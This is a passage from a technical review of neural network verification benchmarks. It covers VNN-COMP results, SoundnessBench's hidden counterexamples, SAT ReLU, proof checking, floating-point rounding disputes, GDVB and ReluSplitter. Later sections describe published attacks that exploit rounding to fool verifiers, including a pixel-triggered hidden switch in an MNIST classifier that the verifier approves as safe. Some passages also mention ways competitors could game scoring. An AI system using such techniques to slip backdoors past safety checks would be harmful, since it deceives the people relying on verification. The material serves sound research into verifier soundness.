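The study covers only local robustness, and only on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. König and colleagues expect their findings to apply more broadly, because most verification problems can be translated into local robustness problems. But a translated problem may be much easier or harder than the ones they tested, especially if the network has as few inputs as the ACAS Xu networks. König's thesis also acknowledges that current methods do not scale to large language models.

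Only two of the eight programs, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, entered VNN-COMP in 2026. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344.0 points, while nnenum came eleventh of thirteen with 489.3. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which took second to fourth place, were not in the Leiden study, so its tables are a poor guide to which verifier to install today. The study's measures are easy to update from the competition's published result files.

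A harder problem is that the correct verdicts were mostly unknown, as in VNN-COMP, so König and colleagues counted every "sat" or "unsat" as a solved instance. Marginal contribution is especially sensitive to wrong verdicts, because a wrong "unsat" on an instance that no other verifier solves counts as a unique contribution to the portfolio.

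## SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU: test problems whose answers are known

When no verifier finds a counterexample to a property, nobody can tell a correct proof from a false one. VNN-COMP counts an unsat answer as correct until another tool refutes it, so false proofs of such properties earn points.

In 2023, Marabou's unsound results on the vision transformer benchmark went unpenalized in this way. The benchmark's proposers have since warned that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Their warning appears in the benchmark description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

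The same doubt arose in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold and scored 100, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5. No verifier found a counterexample to any of them. ACT's perfect result is surprising because on the CIFAR-100 benchmark of convolutional networks it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The result may still be correct, but there is no way to check this in the competition.

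One remedy is to leave some false properties in the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team did this for CIFAR-100, where about 18 percent of the instances have known counterexamples. But many verifiers run a quick attack before attempting a proof. If the attack succeeds, the verifier reports sat and never runs the proof code, which might contain a bug. Testing that code requires a counterexample that the attack misses.

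### How to hide a counterexample

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with known counterexamples built in. The networks use nine architectures, including convolutional networks, fully connected networks and a small vision transformer. Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, is a co-author.

For each network, the group drew 20 random input points with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates between −1 and 1, and randomly assigned each point to one of two classes. The property is local robustness around the point, with a radius ε of 0.2 or 0.5. For ten of the points, the group also chose a counterexample by moving every coordinate up or down by 98 to 100 percent of ε, which puts it near a corner of the allowed box. The other ten are regular instances with no planted counterexample, included so that developers cannot assume that every property is false.

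Training then has two conflicting goals. At the planted point, the wrong class must score higher than the right one, so the training program minimises

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01).

This training objective reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The usual objective would keep widening the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a wide lead makes the point easier for attacks to find.

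Everywhere else in the box, the network must answer correctly. In each round of training, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the box for inputs that the network misclassifies. It moves an input step by step in the direction that most lowers the right class's score relative to the other classes, without leaving the box. The program then trains the network to classify the attack's results correctly. Correcting the network on one input tends to bring back errors on earlier ones, so the program trains on the results from the last 300 rounds together.

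Both techniques were necessary. In four test settings, the full method produced an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of 10. Without the 0.01 limit on the lead, the average fell to between 0 and 1.2. When the method used attack results from only the last round or the last ten rounds, the average was zero.

After training, the group attacked the networks using PGD with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps, compared with at most 150 of each during training. It also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. All 260 planted points had become real counterexamples, but only 206 passed every check. The group discarded the other 54, including all ten from one network. In the two networks the group examined more closely, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from a correctly classified input, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

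### False proofs and the bugs behind them

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 instances, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting a problem, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 competition versions. All the proofs that the verifiers reported in this table are false.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks concerned |
|---|---|---|
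| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | tanh (10), transformers (19) |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. The bug affected average pooling layers, which slide a small window across an image and replace the values in each window with their average. The windows may lie side by side or overlap, but auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the step between windows always equaled their width. When the step was different, it returned wrong bounds without warning. Zhou and colleagues tested the version of α,β-CROWN that had won VNN-COMP 2024. The library's developers used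 the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the correction.

This case also shows that agreement between verifiers can be misleading. Two of the strongest programs in the field gave the same false answers because they shared a library, and a majority vote would have counted one program's answer as confirmation of the other's.

Marabou's 2023 version falsely proved 19 of the 20 transformer properties, so SoundnessBench could have exposed the fault behind Marabou's competition result that year. Marabou's developers again suspect the connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. DelBugV, a program by Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz, helps with debugging by shrinking a network that triggers a bug. It needs a triggering example to start from, which SoundnessBench can provide.

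The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of soundness than they look, because a verifier that always runs out of time can't give a false proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou also proved none of the regular instances on the average pooling and tanh networks, and neither tool supports the transformers.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four convolutional networks to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark caught it. In one experiment, they shrank the input range and all the intermediate bounds by a fixed fraction. A cut of just over 2 percent excludes the planted points, so a proof no longer covers them. But the first false proof appeared only at cuts of 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network. With smaller cuts, the verifiers were presumably still too weak to finish a proof in time.

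In the other experiment, the broken verifiers discarded a random share of the subproblems created by branch and bound. The first false proof appeared when they discarded 38 to 45 percent. A verifier that silently ignored a third of its subproblems would therefore have passed on all four networks. Passing SoundnessBench is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound, although the benchmark can prove that a verifier is unsound.

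### Logic formulas as networks

The known answers in SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, come from logic instead of training. Each of its 100 instances encodes a random formula in 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A formula has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". It is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable and fifty are not. They have between 2 and 100 variables, and up to five times as many clauses.

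Manino took the idea for the encoding from the Reluplex paper. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", one ReLU is enough:

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)).

The expression inside the ReLU is 1 minus the number of true terms in the clause. If no term is true, which happens only for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the clause fails and the ReLU returns 1. If at least one term is true, the expression is zero or negative and the ReLU returns 0. Subtracting the ReLU outputs for all clauses from 1 gives the output y₁, which equals 1 if every clause holds and is at most 0 otherwise.

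But a verifier may choose any input between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, each clause has three terms of ½, the expression inside its ReLU is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and no clause signals a failure. Every formula would look satisfiable. The network therefore needs a second output that detects values other than 0 and 1. For each variable, it can compute

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x after that, so on [0, 1] it is zero only at 0 and 1. The output y₂ is the sum of these terms, so it is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1.

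These formulas agree with Manino's description of the benchmark, which requires y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 and gives the hidden layer c + 2v units for c clauses and v variables. Each clause uses one hidden unit, and each variable uses two, one for ReLU(2x − 1) and one to carry x through the layer. The verifier should answer "sat" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A small unsatisfiable example has three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, negated or not. Every assignment of zeros and ones to the variables violates exactly one clause, so y₁ is 0 at all eight corners of the input box. The network has 8 + 6 = 14 hidden units, and the correct verdict is unsat.

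SAT ReLU is hard for verifiers that rely on sampling because counterexamples exist only at isolated corners. SobolBox samples inputs and, in 2025, could answer unsat when it was confident but not certain. That year it found 10 correct counterexamples on this benchmark and received 33 penalties. In 2026 it found 49 counterexamples, never answered unsat and received no penalties. SuperSimple received 14 penalties in the regular track in 2026, all of them on SAT ReLU. The published totals don't separate wrong verdicts from missing or invalid counterexamples, but either way a synthetic benchmark revealed faults that the realistic ones had not.

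It also tests whether a verifier can prove true properties. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples in both years but proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable instances in 2025 and 39 in 2026. Four verifiers solved all 100 instances in 2026, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

SAT ReLU's networks have a single hidden layer and no pooling, so they could not have revealed the bug in auto_LiRPA. They are also easy to recognise. A developer could write a program that recovers the formula from the weights and passes it to an ordinary logic solver. The program would score 100 without being able to verify any other network. There is no sign that anyone has done this.

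### SoundnessBench as a competition benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of SoundnessBench in VNN-COMP 2025. It had 50 instances, none of them regular, and a larger network of about 1.7 million parameters. According to its description, every instance was sat and an unsat answer probably meant a bug.

Announcing the answers weakened the test, because a team tuning its tool for the competition could have switched off proofs for this benchmark and run only attacks, avoiding any risk of a false proof. That would be sensible in a competition, but it would defeat the purpose of using the benchmark to find bugs.

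α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples and NeuralSAT found 30. The result says little about how well α,β-CROWN searches in general, because its own team had proposed the benchmark and knew how the counterexamples had been hidden. NeuralSAT answered unsat on 12 instances and CORA on 18. The official ranking nevertheless counted all 30 of these answers as correct, and CORA received 36 points out of 100 for them. In a second scoring, which allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding errors, both verifiers were penalised and scored 0.

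As the dispute shows, giving the wrong class only a narrow lead helps keep a counterexample hidden but also lets rounding erase that lead easily. Kaulen and colleagues planned to explore using the known answers directly in such cases, and Ladner and colleagues repeated the plan a year later.

The 2026 version had 60 instances and a second network with skip connections, and its description no longer included the statement that all the answers were sat. Five verifiers each proved 14 properties, so some properties in the set are now apparently true. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, but α,β-CROWN also received its only regular-track penalty here and came second on the benchmark. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and scored 0.

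Both competition versions use only standard operations such as convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs. Most verifiers support these, so more can take part, but the test leaves out the less common operations where the known bugs were. In the original experiments, every false proof involved average pooling, tanh or transformers, and none occurred on plain ReLU networks.

### Verifiers that show their work

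Planted counterexamples can catch a false proof only on the networks that contain them. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) wanted evidence for every unsat answer, including those on networks whose correct answers are unknown. They extended Marabou to output a proof that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can examine. The user then has to trust the checker but not the verifier. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this is attractive because a mature verifier is so complex that proving it correct directly would be close to infeasible.

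The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each branching point records a split, and each end point records why that case contains no counterexample. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 1 and the property y < 1.5. After a split at x = 0, the network reduces to y = x in the case x ≥ 0, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

y − x = 0, x ≤ 1, −y ≤ −1.5.

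Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The proof for this case is the list of the lines' multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) relies on the Farkas lemma, which guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the splits and multipliers may take hours, but checking one case takes only arithmetic.

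If a numerical error leads Marabou to a false unsat, the lines will not add up to a contradiction and the checker will warn the user. The checker may also reject a correct verdict when only the proof is flawed. Isac and colleagues suggest solving that case again with another proof-producing solver and inserting the new proof into the tree.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. The checker must visit every part of the proof tree, so its running time grows too. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making the proofs smaller.

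Proof production is also limited in coverage. Zhou and colleagues object that it is tied to one verifier and cannot test the many others developed independently. Marabou did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have since written a NeurIPS 2025 paper with Matthew Dwyer on generating and checking proofs. The VNN-COMP organisers called mandatory proofs for unsat answers a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

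The checker can also have faults. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou itself, is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have since built a certified checker, which comes with a formal proof that it is correct.

Even a perfect checker only confirms that a proof is valid for the problem it is given. The auto_LiRPA bug was a mistake about what a layer computes. If a verifier and its checker shared the code that interprets the network, such a mistake could lead the checker to accept a valid proof about the wrong function. A planted counterexample can expose the mistake because anyone can run it through the original network with separate software.

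## The disputed counterexamples of 2025: rounding errors that change the ranking

In VNN-COMP 2025, some reported counterexamples violated the property on the computer where the verifier found them but not on the computer where the organisers replayed them. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding and write that they had not encountered the problem in earlier competitions.

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps only about seven digits of each number, so the order of operations can change the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in the more precise 64-bit format. Adding 2,020 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 2,020 is too small to change the larger number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 2,020 gives 2,020. Different machines may add up the products in a layer in different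 orders, so their outputs can differ in the last digits. These differences rarely matter unless the output is almost exactly at the limit that the property sets.

### Two rankings from the same runs

The organisers presented the results in July 2025, and the dispute came up while they were preparing the written report. In November, Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that there would be two sets of results. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers replayed it, while the second allowed it to miss by up to 10⁻⁶. The official ranking used the first set. The table covers the regular track and counts sat answers without a counterexample as errors.

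| Verifier | Score, no tolerance | Score, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

With the tolerance, NNV loses 99.1 points and drops from fifth place to sixth. It swaps places with nnenum, whose score hardly changes.

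Accepting more counterexamples produces more errors because each newly accepted counterexample overturns every unsat answer on the same instance. Each of those answers then receives a 150-point penalty instead of 10 points. The published counts fit this explanation exactly. Every verifier has the same number of correct sat answers in both sets, and each lost as many correct unsat answers as it gained errors: 382 for SobolBox, 19 for NNV, 18 for CORA, 12 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT.

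SobolBox lost 382 unsat answers because they were only confident guesses. The other verifiers lost 51 between them, so SobolBox was the only one to lose an answer on at least 331 of the 382 instances. This suggests that most of those properties were false and that SobolBox had missed the counterexamples.

The number of errors is a poor predictor of points lost. SobolBox's 382 extra errors reduced its score by 64.3 points, less than NNV lost with 19 extra errors, because a verifier's total on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. α,β-CROWN gained 33.1 points although its answer counts did not change. Its 1,600 points are the maximum for 16 benchmarks, so the whole gain came from lower scores for other verifiers that had outscored it on at least one benchmark.

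Every property in SoundnessBench was false, so every unsat answer there was wrong. CORA's 18 and NeuralSAT's 12 overturned answers match their unsat answers on that benchmark, so the scoring with tolerance gave the right result there.

### A counterexample to a true property

A tolerance can also penalise a correct proof. Take the one-input network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y is 1, so the property

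y < 1.0000005

holds, and a verifier that proves it is right to answer unsat. A counterexample would need y to be at least 1.0000005. But a checker that lets the output miss by 10⁻⁶ accepts any y of at least 0.9999995, and x = 1 gives y = 1. By the checker's standard, a second verifier that answers sat and submits x = 1 is also correct. If the accepted counterexample then overrules the proof, the first verifier loses 150 points for a correct answer.

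A tolerance on the input causes a similar problem. The input x = 1.0000006 lies outside the permitted range, but by less than 10⁻⁶. It gives y = 1.0000006, which violates the property even with no tolerance on the output.

Ladner and colleagues explain that such a tolerance changes the problem. The verifier receives the property y < 1.0000005, but the checker in effect tests its answer against y < 0.9999995, which is false.

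Removing the tolerance creates the opposite risk. Suppose the property is y < 1 and a larger network's exact output is 1 for some permitted input. That input is a genuine counterexample, but a strict checker will reject it if the reference computer rounds the output to 0.9999999.

### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers treated inputs and outputs differently. The checker first tests whether the submitted input lies in the permitted set, with no tolerance. It then runs the input through the network with fixed software (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12) on an ordinary processor. It ignores any output value the verifier reported.

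If the resulting output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is "correct" and counts against every verifier that answered unsat. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". The verifier that submitted it gets no penalty, but it does not count against verifiers that answered unsat. Ladner and colleagues are not quite consistent about the points for this second class, reserving the regular score for exact counterexamples in one sentence and giving full points to tolerated ones in another.

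In the example above, x = 1 now counts as correct with tolerance, and the tool that proved the property keeps its points. The checker rejects x = 1.0000006 because it is outside the permitted range.

The rule removes the worst consequence of the 2025 tolerance, since a near miss can no longer turn another team's correct proof into an error. However, opposite verdicts can still both earn points, as apparently happened on the adaptive cruise control benchmark in 2026. The new tolerance is a hundred times as wide as the old one. If near misses earn full points, a team could gain points by reporting sat whenever its search comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, even if the property is true.

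The effect of an absolute tolerance also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the output of the example network by 1,000 changes the property to y < 1000.0005, which is the same question in different units. But x = 1 now gives 1,000 and misses by 0.0005, which is more than the tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so an answer that was tolerated before is now incorrect.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They concede that the reference run also rounds, so its result may differ from that of the exact arithmetic many verifiers assume. A counterexample extremely close to the limit could therefore still be classified differently depending on the details of the computation. Using the same software for every check makes the competition's decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on the implementation. The reference environment is also only partly fixed, because each check ran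 on the processor of the machine type the team had chosen.

### How rounding can defeat a verifier

The borderline cases of 2025 arose without anyone attacking the verifiers' arithmetic, but earlier research had shown that an attacker can create such cases on purpose. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on Gurobi.

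They started with an image that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened it until the verifier only just accepted it. Next, they used the verifier to find the permitted input on which the network came closest to a mistake. Finally, they changed the pixels of that input at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, and kept the changes that brought the running network closer to a wrong answer. They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions in the machine learning library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassification that MIPVerify had ruled out. In 18 of these, the network misclassified the input found with the verifier before they made any random changes.

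Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for images at the very edge of robustness, so this does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong. The number of cases depended heavily on how the software computed convolutions. The Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 cases, while another method on the same graphics card accounted for eight.

Less precise verifiers were harder to attack in this way. CROWN, an incomplete method based on bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds provided an accidental safety margin, but this did not help when the attacker could also choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN verified as robust and found counterexamples with all five ways of computing convolutions.

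Zombori and colleagues built a network in which the rounding error is large. One of its neurons adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer, 1. The solver inside MIPVerify may add the numbers in another order, lose the 1 to rounding, and get 0. The verifier then misses a region of inputs that belong to the other class. The group tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly declared the network safe every time.

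They also showed how to use this network as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. The top left pixel is black in every MNIST image, so they used a slightly brighter pixel there as the trigger. The verifier treats the altered classifier exactly like the original, but the attacker can make the altered classifier give any answer. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, though they expect others are possible.

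Verifiers can guard against rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, found that few verifiers do this. PyRAT does it on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over the direction of rounding. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in VNN-COMP 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so its guarantee may have been weaker in 2026. Tsao and Talbot propose a new solver, JET, that rounds safely on GPUs, and have tested it on SAT ReLU.

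Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that careful rounding in the verifier does not guarantee how a network will behave when it runs. Their attack exploits the difference between the exact network and the running one, rather than errors in the verifier's arithmetic. They describe a classifier that behaves well in exact arithmetic but swaps its two classes in one particular computing environment. A verifier that analyses the exact network correctly will approve it. According to Szász and colleagues, such networks provably mislead every sound verifier they know of, so a sound proof about the exact network may not apply to the one in use.

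### Testing the program instead of the formula

One response is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, NeuroCodeBench 2.0. It contains 912 examples, each a C program with a property to check. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 examples and fails in 462.

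SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a sigmoid, shows why the distinction matters:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign(x) never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but a slightly larger input, about 15.000003, gives about 0.93749994. The 32-bit program therefore violates the property that a larger input never gives a smaller output.

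Manino and colleagues established most of the correct verdicts independently of the verifiers. For functions with one input, they tested every 32-bit number. They designed other examples so that the answer follows from the construction, as in SAT ReLU. The exceptions are 331 examples translated from VNN-COMP 2022, for which they had to trust the competition's unsat verdicts. They reran the competition's counterexamples on the C programs. For two of the 208 properties with counterexamples, none of the recorded inputs still violated the property, so they dropped those two.

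Eight general-purpose software verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per example and ran with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024. In the table, a false alarm is a report that a true property fails, and a missed bug is a report that a false property holds.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Missed bugs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
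| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers were right on 11 percent of the examples and wrong on 3 percent. They did best on single layers, where they solved 42 percent. On complete networks, the average was below 10 percent in every category. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement learning examples from VNN-COMP, and the other seven verifiers solved none. No verifier solved any of the 35 examples with networks that estimate probability densities. The networks in these two categories have only 64 to 512 neurons.

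Everyone who wrote the study helps develop ESBMC, which had the best record among the programs that made no errors. They say they treated it as an outside tool and did not change it for the study, and they report unflattering results for other versions. The 2025 version solved 231 examples but made ten errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none. An older version had made 295 errors, mostly because of a serious bug in an unrelated algorithm. Nobody had noticed the bug until the group released the first NeuroCodeBench, a benchmark with known answers.

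Even a C program does not fully determine what the network computes. Functions such as the exponential come from the standard mathematical library, and the C standard allows their results to vary between systems. Manino and colleagues assumed that the library always returns the correctly rounded value, and they warn that some of their verdicts could be wrong if it does not. For the 180 examples that use such functions, they also supplied the code of one such library, MUSL. This removed almost all the errors of CBMC and Pinaka, but CPAChecker and PeSCo then gave mostly wrong answers.

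### Which network should a benchmark test?

VNN-COMP in effect tests the mathematical function, because its verifiers are supposed to reason about exact real numbers, according to Manino and colleagues. The correct answer therefore does not depend on a graphics card or a software update, and researchers can compare algorithms without first agreeing on how computers should do the arithmetic. Using real numbers also keeps the problems tractable. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2025 had roughly 800 times as many parameters as the largest in NeuroCodeBench, and the software verifiers failed on networks far smaller than VNN-COMP's largest.

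Zombori and colleagues consider exact arithmetic the wrong goal because no deployed network uses it. They want a proof to cover the network as computers run it, whatever the order of the additions. Manino and colleagues also want to verify the network as it runs, but only as implemented in one specific C program. Their proof would not carry over to another implementation, but the proof Zombori and colleagues want would be much harder to obtain.

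The mathematical function is a reasonable choice for ranking algorithms, provided that most properties hold or fail by more than the likely rounding error. Organisers could check this by moving each limit slightly and flagging the instances whose verdict changes. The case for testing the program is much stronger when the goal is to certify a device, especially if the user does not trust the network's supplier.

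Jia and Rinard reject the use of a safety margin, such as proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the margin is larger than the rounding error. They see more promise in quantised networks, which restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The program then matches the mathematical function, whatever the order of the additions. VNN-COMP already has a similar benchmark of three traffic sign classifiers whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, but two of them also contain ordinary real-valued parameters.

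## GDVB and ReluSplitter: generating test problems that are varied and hard enough

A problem that all verifiers solve, or that none solve, does not show which verifier is better. If k of ten verifiers solve a problem, it separates k(10 − k) of the 45 possible pairs, which is 25 pairs if five solve it and nine if one or nine do. As verifiers improve, all ten solve more of the problems in a fixed benchmark, and the benchmark becomes saturated.

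Several VNN-COMP benchmarks had reached this point by 2026. Seven verifiers solved all 62 aircraft maintenance instances, and six solved all 72 instances of a benchmark on slanted MNIST digits. The traffic sign benchmark had nearly the opposite problem, since no verifier proved any property and only three found counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues describe a simple test for saturation that uses SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier written by Konstantin Kaulen. SuperSimple runs an attack, computes bounds with CROWN and an optimised version of it, and never splits a problem. If it solves almost every instance in a benchmark, that benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress. It solved 149 of 150 instances on malware classification and 147 of 180 in the CORA team's benchmark, where the best verifiers solved 152. On CIFAR-100, it proved no properties.

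One remedy is a steady supply of new problems. Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, point out that since 2017 the SAT competition for logic solvers has required each entrant to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of them neither too easy nor too hard. They wrote a program, GDVB, that generates new problems for neural network verification.

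### GDVB: many variants of one problem

GDVB starts from one network and one property, called the seed, and produces variants that differ in features known to affect verifiers. It is meant to reduce the bias from developers choosing their own test problems. To find the relevant features, Xu and colleagues changed one feature at a time in MNIST classifiers and checked local robustness.

| Feature changed | Verifier | Effect |
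|---|---|---|
| Neurons (16, 64 or 256) | Planet | more neurons could take longer |
| Layers (1, 2 or 4, with 256 neurons in total) | Planet | more layers could take longer |
| Convolutional or fully connected layer | ERAN (DeepPoly bounds) | number of properties decided changed |
| Activation function (ReLU, sigmoid or tanh) | ERAN (DeepPoly bounds) | number decided changed |
| Number of inputs | BaB | more inputs could mean more properties decided |
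| Range of each input | ERAN (DeepZono bounds) | wider ranges could mean fewer decided |
| Radius (0.01 to 0.1) | Reluplex | a larger radius could take longer |
| Centre point of the property | Neurify | number decided changed |
| Starting weights (10 trainings) | Planet | number decided changed |

These trials showed that the same feature can affect two verifiers differently. A larger radius slowed Reluplex but not Neurify, so varying only the radius would reveal much more about Reluplex than about Neurify. The trials do not rank the features, because the group was only checking whether each feature affected at least one verifier.

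GDVB controls seven of the nine features. It leaves out the activation function because ERAN was the only tested verifier that supported anything but ReLU. It deals with starting weights by training each network several times. With five or six settings per feature, there are 112,500 combinations, too many to train and verify.

A covering array keeps the number of problems manageable by including every pair of settings in at least one problem, but not every full combination. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three features (neurons, convolutional layers and fully connected layers), each at 100 or 50 percent of the seed's value. There are eight possible combinations, but four are enough to include every pair of values for any two features: (100, 100, 100), (100, 50, 50), (50, 100, 50) and (50, 50, 100). Because (50, 50, 50) is missing, the test would not reveal an effect that appears only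 when all three are small. GDVB can also cover triples, which requires more problems.

Each combination specifies a new network. One of the seeds, DAVE-2, has about 82,700 neurons and takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle for a car. An example property is that the angle changes by at most 5 degrees if no input value changes by more than 0.02. For the combination (50, 100, 50), GDVB deletes two of the four fully connected layers at random and shrinks the remaining layers until about half the neurons are left. It then trains the new network to reproduce the seed's outputs, a method called distillation.

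Xu and colleagues generated 30 problems from an MNIST classifier and 44 from DAVE-2, trained each network five times with different seeds, and gave nine verifiers four hours per problem. Neurify and ERAN with DeepPoly bounds solved the most problems in both sets, averaging 22.0 and 21.0 on MNIST and 19.2 and 18.4 on DAVE-2. Planet solved more problems than Reluplex on MNIST (7.0 to 3.2) but fewer on DAVE-2 (3.4 to 4.4). No other verifiers changed order between the two sets, and the gap between these two on DAVE-2 was smaller than the variation between trainings. Changing the seed therefore had little effect on the ranking.

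The mix of problems within a set mattered more. On the DAVE-2 problems, Reluplex appeared to do better than Planet on small, fully connected networks and worse on networks with convolutions or more neurons. If one tester had used only the first type and another only the second, they could have published opposite rankings. ERAN's more refined bounds did worse on networks with many layers than the simpler bounds they were built on, and a set of shallow networks might not have revealed this. Xu and colleagues also warn that many verifiers would get similar scores if all the networks had fewer than 1,000 neurons.

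GDVB is time-consuming to use, since generating and training the DAVE-2 variants took 158 hours. Distillation also changes what the network computes, so the variants' verdicts are unknown even when the seed's verdict is known.

### ReluSplitter: the same function, with more cases to check

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a program that avoids both drawbacks. It makes a network harder to verify without changing the function the network computes. It needs no training data and takes less than five seconds per instance.

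The method relies on the difference between stable and unstable neurons. A ReLU is stable if it stays in one phase for every permitted input, so a verifier never has to split on it. For x between 1 and 3, ReLU(x) is always equal to x and is therefore stable. But on the same range

x = 2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x).

At x = 1 the right-hand side is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and at x = 3 it is 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. Both new ReLUs switch phase at x = 2, so one stable neuron has become two unstable ones.

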